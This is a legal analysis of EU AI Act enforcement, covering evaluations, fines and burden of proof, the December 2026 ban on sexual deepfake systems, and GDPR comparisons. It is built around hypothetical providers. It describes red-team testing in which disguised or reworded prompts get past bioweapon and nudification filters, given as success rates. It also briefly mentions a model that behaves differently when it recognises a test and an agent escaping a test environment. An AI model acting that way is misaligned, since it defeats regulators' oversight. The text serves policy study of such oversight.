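| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| Evaluation to check compliance (92) | The provider's information is insufficient |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk (92) | The model is in the systemic-risk category |
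| Request for safeguards against a systemic risk (93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Urgent interim order | A risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" of an infringement |
| Fine (101) | A finding that the provider committed an infringement intentionally or negligently |

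### From an alert to an evaluation

Before release, the attackers Cedar hired got a detailed answer about biological weapons past its filter in 12 of 1,000 attempts. Six months after release, a researcher publishes a new way of disguising such questions. Several members of the scientific panel try it on Cedar's public service and get answers that alarm them.

Article 90 of the AI Act requires the scientific panel to describe the facts and give its reasons when it sends the AI Office a qualified alert. The panel therefore has to produce some evidence, but it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. It may also include information it gathered on its own initiative. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 votes if all 60 experts the European Commission recruited are still members.

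The Commission does not need an alert to evaluate a model, and does not have to act on one. Under Article 92, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. To check compliance, it must also have tried to get the information from Cedar, and Cedar could object that its answers were sufficient. Cedar could not make that objection if the Office were investigating systemic risk, because the only other condition then is that the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

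The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with Cedar about its internal tests and safeguards before it requests access to the model. The access request must state its purpose and the reasons for it, though the Act doesn't require reasons in an information request. Cedar must then give the testers access to the model, and refusing is a separate ground for a fine.

### What the testers can see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), here called the Procedural Regulation, sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers over model providers began.

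In its decision, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and the computers that host it, as well as Cedar's public service. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. They may get the same access as Cedar's own employees, or more. The decision can also set a minimum speed and volume of access, so Cedar cannot comply by allowing testers only a few queries an hour.

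The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Cedar could reasonably object to handing over the weights if the AI Office only wants to know how often the filter fails. But ordinary access will not be enough if the Office wants to know what the model can do without the filter, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The Commission may also require Cedar to switch off any logging that could record the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, Cedar could use logs of the testers' questions to train the model to refuse them, and the model could then pass the next test without being any safer against other questions. But without logs, Cedar has no record of its own, so if it later claims that the testers set up the filter wrongly, it will have to rely on the Commission's records.

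The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and any contracts they had with Cedar or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. This is probably sensible, because many of the people who know how to test such models will already have worked for a developer as outside evaluators under the Code of Practice.

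Cedar may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of the objection only if Cedar's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Cedar therefore bears the burden of persuasion, with a very high standard of proof, and the Commission may keep the expert even if Cedar meets it. Suppose one of the experts is a panel member who voted for the alert. The Act requires experts to be able to work objectively, so Cedar could object that she has already made up her mind, but her vote hardly proves this unequivocally. The Commission would still be wise to choose someone else, because Cedar could repeat the complaint in court.

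### Measures, commitments and interim orders

With the new disguise, the Commission's testers get 45 detailed answers in 1,000 attempts. Two biologists separately judge which of those answers would help a beginner. The first picks 30 and the second picks 8. Cedar suspends an account after five blocked attempts, so someone with a single account has about a 14% chance of getting a useful answer by the first biologist's count and about 4% by the second's. Cedar had estimated this chance at 6% before release and decided that the risk was acceptable.

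Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. These results would probably meet that test, because the Commission would only have to show that 14% is a serious possibility supported by evidence, not that it is the right figure. The EU courts have accepted similar reasoning for other precautions. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), what is now the General Court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, holding that the authorities did not need conclusive proof of the risk as long as the scientific data adequately supported it.

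Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on representatives of foreign providers, but it does not mention Article 55, on systemic risk. The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before it can require a safeguard such as a better filter. Yet the paragraph on withdrawing a model does not mention an evaluation. A court would probably not let the Commission withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it needs to require an improvement, because EU measures must be proportionate.

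Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Cedar could be fined for refusing. To fine Cedar, the Commission would have to show that it made a lawful request and that Cedar intentionally or negligently failed to comply. It would not have to show that the original filter broke Article 55. Cedar's best defence would be that the concern was not serious or not substantiated, which is harder to argue than that the Commission has failed to prove an infringement. The power to make these requests is probably the Commission's most useful one when the tests are inconclusive.

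Cedar can also avoid the argument by offering commitments. If it promises to suspend accounts after two blocked attempts instead of five, the chance per account falls to about 6%, the level Cedar accepted at the start, even on the stricter biologist's count. The Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, so neither side has the burden of persuading anyone about the old filter. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in competition law, where a company settles without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

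The consequences are less clear if Cedar breaks its promise. The Procedural Regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as an infringement. Competition law does, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer users a choice of browser. To fine Cedar, the Commission would have to argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure, or prove the original infringement.

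In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning the evidence supports one at first sight. In *La Cinq* (1992), a competition case, the EU court ruled that the Commission was wrong to require a clear and flagrant infringement, because the test at this stage is less demanding than for a final decision. On that reading, the stricter biologist's count might be enough for an order against Cedar.

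Such an order could hurt Cedar more than a fine. If its yearly turnover is €2 billion and a quarter of that comes from selling this model in the EU, three months off the market would cost it €125 million in sales. The largest fine it could face for one infringement is €60 million.

Cedar could argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under two articles that allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. An order banning a model does not look much like either. No court has considered the point.

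### How proceedings for a fine work

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four infringements by providers: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, mishandling an information request, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for each is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Those figures come from the separate rules on fines for giving authorities misleading information about AI systems.

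For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. Alder, the small company with the recruitment program, benefits from a rule that applies the lower of two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule for small model providers. In theory, a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined €15 million, three quarters of its turnover, although any fine must be proportionate. When it sets the amount, the Commission must also take account of any commitments the provider made under Article 93.

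Before it fines Cedar, the Commission must send Cedar its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Cedar has at least 21 days to reply and can use up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives good reasons, but the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. Since the Code allows about four weeks for most outside evaluations, Cedar will struggle to get a new test done in 21 days and will mostly have to defend itself with evidence it already has.

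Once Cedar has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. The complete documents go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share them with Cedar's staff. If the test questions are an evaluator's business secret, the engineers who built the filter may never see which ones got past it.

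Access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. Suppose the testers had run an earlier batch of 1,000 attempts and got only 15 answers. Cedar would want to use that result, but the Commission might class it as an internal working document, and with logging switched off, Cedar may not know that the batch exists. In competition cases, companies have a right to documents that could help their defence, and a court would probably require the same here. The AI Office could help by putting the complete record of every evaluation on the file from the start.

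The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. The five years start again each time the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time in court. If Cedar repairs its filter in June 2028, it could still be fined for the old one in 2038. Once the decision to fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

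### The rules the EU courts apply to competition fines

Article 101 allows a fine when "the Commission finds" an intentional or negligent infringement, so the Commission has to show that one occurred. Under the Procedural Regulation, the limits on access to the file do not stop the Commission from using information "necessary to prove an infringement". That clause is about confidentiality, but it implies that the Commission has to prove the infringement. Neither text sets a standard of proof or specifies what happens if the evidence leaves a doubt.

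For competition fines, the EU courts have settled who must prove the case and what happens when doubt remains. In *E.ON Energie* (2012), the Commission had fined the energy company €38 million after finding a broken seal on a room it had closed overnight during an inspection of the company's offices. The Court of Justice confirmed that companies facing such fines are presumed innocent. Any doubt the judges still have must count in the company's favour, and the Commission therefore bears the burden of persuasion.

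E.ON still lost, though it had suggested that the seal might have been too old or that a cleaning product had damaged it. The Court held that once the Commission has evidence that is in principle sufficient, a company cannot defeat it merely by suggesting that something might have made it unreliable. The company must prove that the circumstance existed and that it undermines the evidence, unless the Commission's own conduct made such proof impossible. That exception could help Cedar if the Commission had switched off the logs Cedar needed.

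The standard of proof is high but not numerical. In *JFE Engineering* (2004), a case about a steel tube cartel, the EU court required "sufficiently precise and consistent evidence" to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. Individual items of evidence do not have to meet that standard on their own, because the judges assess the evidence as a whole.

The courts also examine technical evidence closely. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly on the basis of an economic test meant to show whether a rival as efficient as Intel could have matched its rebates. The General Court found errors in how the Commission carried out the test and annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal two years later. An AI Office that bases a fine on its own evaluation should expect judges to check the sample size, grading and choice of prompts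 as closely.

Negligence is easier for the Commission to prove. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if its lawyers had told it that the conduct was legal. A developer probably could not avoid a fine by showing that its lawyers had misread Article 55, either.

Nobody has yet tested whether these rules carry over to the AI Act, but there are good reasons to think they do. The Commission imposes the fines in both areas, Article 101 of the AI Act uses the same words about intention and negligence, and the presumption of innocence comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies whatever the subject. But the AI Act lacks the express provision on the burden of proof found in EU competition law. The Commission could also argue, as a national authority might against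 Alder, that failing to "demonstrate" compliance is itself an infringement.

That argument would in effect make Cedar prove its innocence. The European Court of Human Rights allows some presumptions against an accused person, within reasonable limits (*Salabiaku v France*, 1988). The EU's legislators could perhaps have written one into Article 101, but a court would probably expect clearer wording than "demonstrate" before finding one there.

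### A missing risk assessment

Suppose Cedar examined the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but never considered whether its model could manipulate large numbers of people. The Code of Practice, which Cedar signed, requires it to assess this risk. When the AI Office asks for the assessment, Cedar has none to send.

Article 55 requires the provider to assess possible systemic risks, so failing to assess them is the infringement. The Commission must prove that the duty applied to Cedar's model and that no assessment exists. It can use its own classification decision and Cedar's reply as evidence. It does not need to run a test or show that anyone has come to harm.

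Cedar has few defences. It could say that manipulation was not a possible risk for this model, but it would have needed some assessment to know that. It could say that its engineers discussed the question without taking notes, but *E.ON Energie* suggests that it would then have to prove that the discussion took place and amounted to an assessment. It also could not easily deny negligence, because it signed a document that names the risk. A developer that had not signed the Code could defend itself slightly more easily, because it could argue that Article 55 does not list the risks to examine.

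Later tests may show that the model is no better at manipulation than a newspaper advertisement. Cedar would still have broken Article 55. But the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement when it sets the fine, so the amount should be well below €60 million.

### A disputed conclusion

Suppose Cedar assessed every risk and documented every test, but the Commission disagrees with its conclusion about biological weapons. To fine Cedar, the Commission must persuade a court that the company failed to mitigate the risk. It has no legal limit to measure the risk against, because Cedar set the criteria itself. Cedar's estimate of 6% also falls between the estimates of the Commission's own biologists, 4% and 14%.

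A judge who reads all this might think it 60% likely that the filter was inadequate. That would be enough if the Commission only had to show that its case was more likely than not, but it falls far short of a firm conviction, so Cedar gets the benefit of the doubt. The court could appoint its own experts, as the Court of Justice did in a 1993 case about wood pulp producers. Those experts found another plausible explanation for the producers' similar prices, and the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings. In Cedar's case, a court-appointed biologist might only give a figure that differs from the two the court already has.

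The 45 answers are also weak evidence that Cedar was negligent when it launched the model, because the disguise that produced them became public only six months later.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, traces part of the difficulty to the criteria. Providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing how to make them. A court could not use the taxonomy to decide whether 6% is acceptable. But if the law required providers to fill it in, the Commission could prove from the file that a provider had failed to disclose a choice.

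Even under the present rules, the Commission would do better to look for something Cedar failed to do than to dispute Cedar's conclusion. If a similar disguise was already well known before the release and Cedar's hired attackers never tried it, the Commission could show that the tests fell short of the state of the art that Article 55 requires, without proving what the correct result would have been. If Cedar heard about the new disguise and did nothing for three months, the Commission could rely on the Code's requirement to update the Model Report. Ignoring the Code would be good evidence that Cedar had stopped assessing the risk, even though the Code is not law.

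This gives the Commission a reason to concentrate its fines on missing documents and neglected steps, and developers a reason to write something about every risk. A developer with thorough documentation and a dangerous model is relatively safe from a fine, but less safe from a request under Article 93, for which the Commission needs only a substantiated concern. The request matters more for reducing the danger, because a fine for last year's filter does not improve the current one.

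### The AI Office's capacity and its first cases

Testing models this thoroughly takes people. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That unit size works out to about four employees for each of the roughly ten companies that received the security questions in August, and some of those employees must also read Model Reports and incident reports. The think tank Pour Demain wants 160 supervisors by 2030, which seems modest for this work.

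The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it needs. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance to develop software for evaluating AI agents and tests for biological, cyber and other systemic risks. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Such teams would see tests as they happened, so the Commission would depend less on what a company chose to record.

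Others want the Commission to use its existing powers more fully. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three organisations, including Pour Demain, that asks EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. The letter also calls for the capacity to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results. That capacity should come first, since the Commission would find it hard to defend a fine in court with figures it could not check.

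By early December 2026, there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92 or of proceedings for a fine. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI but described no formal step beyond information requests. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, still described investigations into the companies only as expected.

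If the Commission opens proceedings, it will first have to show that the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico, an official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The lawyers who rely on the Act's exemption for testing disagree, and an agent that escapes a test environment has not obviously been sold or supplied to anyone. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to win that argument before a court considered the safeguards.

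## The December 2026 ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

Cedar has to write down its risk assessments before any official asks for them, so the Commission has something to check. The AI Act requires far less paperwork about the uses of AI it prohibits outright. No provider has to certify in advance that its product avoids these uses, so an authority that suspects a breach has to prove it. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have covered AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For a general-purpose photo editor or chatbot, the new ban depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the text leaves some doubt about who has to prove that.

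### How Article 5 treats a red line

Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and began with eight bans. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them, including social scoring based on unrelated personal data, emotion detection at work, and scraping online photos to build facial-recognition databases. A company that scrapes faces never had to open a file like the one Alder must keep for ten years on its lawful recruitment program.

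Requiring every AI company to prove that it isn't breaking the bans would achieve little. The makers of spam filters and chess programs would have to write reports on social scoring, and a company that did use social scoring could lie in its report.

The authority has to prove different things for different bans. For face scraping, it needs to show little more than the scraping itself. For manipulative techniques, it must also show that they distorted people's behaviour and caused significant harm, or were reasonably likely to. The police carry the burden of persuasion when they want to use live facial recognition in public. They may use it for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, but normally only after convincing a judge or an independent authority that it is necessary.

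The European Commission (2025) has issued non-binding guidelines on the original bans. A Commission official said the Court of Justice would provide the authoritative interpretation.

### The Grok affair

None of the eight bans was aimed at a chatbot that undresses people. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok became able to edit pictures. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users then created large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls and shared them on the social network X. Kroet puts the rate in early January at about 6,700 images an hour, dozens of them involving children, but some reports treat 6,700 as the total for 5 and 6 January. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) links Grok to millions of images. That fits the hourly figure much better, because at that rate Grok would have made a million images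 in about six days.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and X also faced a data-protection investigation. X then restricted images of real people in revealing clothing. In February 2026 the Dutch newspaper AD tested a new version of Grok and concluded that it seemed to have lost all restraint, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. The reported example was a video of the Dutch parliament giving a Nazi salute, which does not show that Grok was undressing people again.

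The DSA could reach X because X is a very large platform. It is weaker against small websites that specialise in undressing people in photos. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Others, for example, had their portrait shown on a page beside a link to an undressing app. The paper criticises the existing rules for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report it, and putting the strongest duties on the largest platforms.

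Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped to design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. In March 2026, lawmakers reached a political deal that included the ban, after a coalition of 57 members pushed for it (The Next Web, *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, 2026).

### The elements of the ban

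Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

The first of these covers less than the public anger over Grok might suggest. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible. Grok's output included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The ban would probably not cover those pictures, so the count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour may include some that it does not prohibit.

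Article 5(1a) prohibits providers from supplying a system intended to make such material. It also prohibits a system intended for something else if its design, training or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

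| Element | Evidence | Who holds it | Who probably has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic intimate material of an identifiable person | The images | Victims, users, testers | The authority |
| No valid consent | The victim's statement, consent records | Victim and provider | The authority, but the provider must produce any consent it relies on |
| Intended purpose | Adverts, instructions, training data | Mostly public | The authority |
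| Foreseeable and reproducible outcome | Repeated tests, complaints, internal warnings | Testers and provider | The authority |
| No significant technical modification | A record of the steps taken to get the image | Users and testers | The authority |
| No reasonable and adequate safeguards | Outside tests, filter design, logs, response to complaints | Mostly the provider | The authority, but the provider must produce evidence of its safeguards |
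| Legal defence for making child material, such as police work | The legal basis for the work | The person who claims the defence | Probably that person, depending on national law |

No court had interpreted any of these elements by early December 2026, and the last column is an inference from the wording. Under the opening words of Article 5(1a), supplying such a system "is only prohibited where" the conditions apply. One of those conditions is that safeguards are missing, so by default the authority has to prove that they are. The legal defence for child material follows the words "except where", and whoever claims an exception usually has to show that it applies.

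The adopted article does not require providers to prove that their systems prevent such material, and a recital cannot create that duty. A regulator could still reply by citing recital 12, under which safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the provider has to show this. The Insider's *В ЕС хотят запретить генерацию интимных изображений реальных людей*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg, said in March 2026 that the proposal would require developers to prove that their systems do not allow such images.

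A court will probably divide the burden of proof between the authority and the provider. Once the authority has shown that a system repeatedly makes prohibited images, a provider that offers no evidence of its safeguards will lose. If the provider offers credible evidence and the court is still unsure, the authority should lose.

Who has to prove consent is also disputed. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Semenzin argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, because victims should not have to prove that they never gave it. EU data-protection law already requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. Under Recital 12, a service intended for intimate images should also have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating consent, and a box where the user ticks "I have permission"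 would hardly qualify. A victim can also enforce the ban directly through a private claim in court, but there she starts with the burden of persuasion.

On the natural reading of the adopted text, the ban applies to a system if its provider fails either to install adequate safeguards or to correct misuse. A provider could argue that the ban applies only if it fails to do both, which is the rule that AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions, had proposed in April.

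The phrase "significant technical modification" matters most for models that anyone can download. Deleting one line of code to turn off a filter is hardly a significant modification, but retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs probably is. A more basic problem is that Article 5 bans AI systems, and the Act treats a model without a user interface or other components as only part of a system. A developer that publishes only a model's parameters could therefore argue that the ban does not apply. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of such models, while AlgorithmWatch worried that a ban could go too far against open-source developers. Recital 12 gives these developers some protection by making the corrective measures depend on how they released the system.

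The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the ban on use does not cover someone who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home, and that case is left to criminal law.

### Thirty images in a thousand attempts

Dogwood, a hypothetical company with a yearly turnover of €300 million, sells a photo editor built on its own general-purpose image model. Users upload a photograph and describe the change they want. Dogwood does not intend the editor to be used for making nudes and has a filter meant to block them.

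The AI Office's testers try 1,000 times to undress adult volunteers in photographs using the editor, and get 30 realistic nude images. The volunteers consented, so these images are not themselves non-consensual, but the editor did not check for consent and would have treated a stranger's photograph the same way. Dogwood replies with a 40-page description of its filter and a pre-launch test in which the filter stopped 1,990 of 2,000 prohibited requests.

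The testers' success rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. Dogwood can say that its filter stops 97% of deliberate attacks. The AI Office can answer, as with Cedar's filter, that a user who makes 23 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one such image. If people make 20,000 attempts a day, the editor produces about 600 such images a day. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither sets a numerical threshold.

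The individual attempts are more useful than the average success rate. Suppose 24 of the 30 images came from 40 attempts that all reworded the request the same way. That method works 60% of the time, while the other 960 attempts succeeded 0.6% of the time. The AI Office can then show that one method works more often than not and takes no technical skill, so it doesn't have to argue about whether 3% is too high.

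The Office must still show that the safeguards were inadequate. If the method had circulated on public forums before launch and Dogwood had tested only direct requests, the Office would have a good case that the filter fell short of the state of the art. Its case would be weak if the method was new and also defeated every competitor's filter, and Dogwood blocked it two days after the first report. If Dogwood had a good filter at launch but then ignored 400 complaints over two months, the Office could use the complaint log to prove that Dogwood failed to correct misuse.

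In all these versions, foreseeability is the easiest element to prove. No maker of photo editors can plausibly claim that it never considered this misuse after Grok and the February 2026 joint statement in which 61 data-protection authorities called for robust safeguards against it.

Dogwood's 40 pages help its defence, but Article 5 did not require them. The editor is not high-risk, and Dogwood's duty to document the underlying model does not necessarily cover the editor's filter. A competitor that never tested its filter would not have broken any documentation rule. The AI Office could still use the lack of tests as evidence, because the competitor would struggle to show that its filter works.

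Testing is harder for child sexual abuse material because making it is generally a crime. Recital 13 allows legitimate use of a system to test its compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. A company in a country without such a defence may be unable to lawfully produce the best evidence that its filter works.

### What the AI Office can do

Dogwood built both the model and the editor, so the AI Office supervises it under Article 75. The Office also supervises Grok because it is built into X, and has a second ground for doing so if the same corporate group provides the model and the chatbot. A national authority normally supervises a website that uses someone else's model to make fake nude images of people. That authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system like Dogwood's, and the Office must respond within four months.

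Articles 75a to 75d, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, let the AI Office seek evidence from Dogwood. The Office can make simple requests, which a company may ignore, but it can also order Dogwood to give access to the editor and explain how it works. An order to retain data would stop Dogwood from deleting its complaint log, but couldn't recover a log that Dogwood never kept.

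The Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though a developer with all its engineers in California has little in Europe to inspect. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

Suppose Dogwood offers to block every reported method within 48 hours and to publish its failure rate each month. Article 75b lets the AI Office make these commitments binding, as it could with Cedar's. If Dogwood then breaks a commitment, the Office can fine it up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office only has to prove that Dogwood broke the commitment. The rules on fines for model providers contain no equivalent.

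The Office can also impose periodic penalties to make Dogwood submit to an inspection or carry out an order. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, which for Dogwood is about €41,000 a day.

The fines for crossing a red line are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Dogwood's maximum is therefore €35 million. As with Alder, the lower figure applies to small companies, so a firm that earns €2 million a year from software that makes fake nude images of people risks a fine of at most €140,000. The authority can also order it to stop. The July amendments extended the lower cap to somewhat larger firms for other breaches, but not for red lines.

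Dogwood might argue that the maximum fine is only 3% or €15 million, because Article 75c puts "any applicable provision" in that category. That argument should fail, because Article 75c refers to all the Act's levels of fine, including the 7% rule, which covers only red lines. The reference to that rule would have no purpose if the lower limit applied to red lines too. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the higher figures.

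The Office will probably have to prove at least negligence before it imposes a fine. Article 99 mentions intention and negligence only as factors that affect the amount of the fine. But data-protection law has similar wording, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a fine under that law requires intention or negligence. If so, Dogwood's quick response to a new method would protect it from a fine even if a court found the filter inadequate.

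Under recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus, the authorities need the company's consent to use information obtained under the DSA when enforcing the AI Act. If the AI Office ever brings a case over Grok, it may have to ask X again for information that another part of the Commission already has.

### A red line that depends on safeguards

Recital 12 expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical capability to make these images. The legislators could have banned every system with that capability instead. An authority could then have proved a breach with a single picture, but the ban would have covered most powerful image generators, including ones with excellent filters.

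Adding safeguards to the definition spares careful providers but makes the ban harder to enforce. The AI Office can prove what Dogwood's editor did with 30 images, but it would be harder to prove that the filter wasn't good enough. That is the kind of disputed judgement that would make it hard to fine Cedar. A filter that matches the state of the art in 2026 may also fall behind it by 2028, so a provider could start breaking the ban without changing its product.

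The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by recommending a standard set of attacks and a maximum failure rate in its guidelines on the new bans. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers would probably tune their filters to the published attacks, so testers would need to keep some attacks secret.

The law could go further if Article 5 were amended to prohibit such a system "unless the provider demonstrates" that its safeguards are adequate. Dogwood would then bear the burden of persuasion. That would be reasonable for an order to improve the filter, but harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence for a fine of up to 7% of turnover. A better first step would be to require providers of image generators to test their safeguards and keep the results. The authority would still have to prove a breach of the ban, but it could punish a provider that had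 never tested.

Philipp Hacker, one of the critics of the systemic-risk rules, told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about protective measures. Those companies have staff and revenue in Europe, so regulators can reach them, but it is hard to prove that their safeguards fell short. Sites built to undress people are harder to reach, though their home pages are usually enough to prove the intended purpose. Nine of the ten most popular in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce it, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. On the same day, the European Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

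## Four other EU laws that place a burden on companies

If a court cannot decide whether Dogwood's filter was good enough, Dogwood will probably escape a fine. Under some other EU laws, the company loses in that situation, at least for certain decisions. Data-protection, chemicals, competition and product-liability law each place part of the burden of proof on companies. Judgments under these laws are a useful guide to how the Court of Justice may read the AI Act, which repeatedly requires providers to "demonstrate" compliance.

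### Data protection: a hacked tax agency

In July 2019 hackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. One of those people, called VB in the court papers, sued the agency for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The agency submitted documents about its security measures. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was at fault, which she could hardly have done without access to its systems.

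The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds both public bodies and companies. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), whoever decides why and how to process personal data (the controller) must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with the law's basic principles. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller must therefore prove that its security was appropriate, even when a victim sues for damages. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate.

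The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and the Court held that a breach alone does not show that the security was inadequate. But the agency could not win on paperwork alone. A national court has to examine what the measures were, how the agency applied them and whether they worked, and it may not treat an expert's report as automatically decisive. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls this the first judgment specifically on those requirements.

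VB still had to prove that she had suffered damage. A well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). If all six million people claimed €510 and won, the agency would owe about €3 billion. A controller with poor security can still avoid paying if it proves that the failure did not cause the damage, but the Court reads this exemption narrowly (European Law Blog, 2024).

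The judgment strengthens the argument a national authority might use against Alder, whose bias test was inconclusive. Articles 11 and 16(k) of the AI Act also use the word "demonstrate". If the Court reads that word as it did in the GDPR, Alder will have the burden of persuasion, and the authority can order a larger test without proving that the program discriminates. The Court described its reading of the GDPR as a rule of general application. It also relied by analogy on *Meta Platforms* (2023), which arose from an order by Germany's competition authority, so the rule does not depend on a private person bringing the claim.

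Alder could reply that Article 16(k) applies only when an authority makes a reasoned request, whereas the GDPR's accountability principle always applies. It could add that the Court was protecting a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not contain. These objections are reasonable in a damages case but weaker against an authority that has made the request. Fines are different because of the presumption of innocence.

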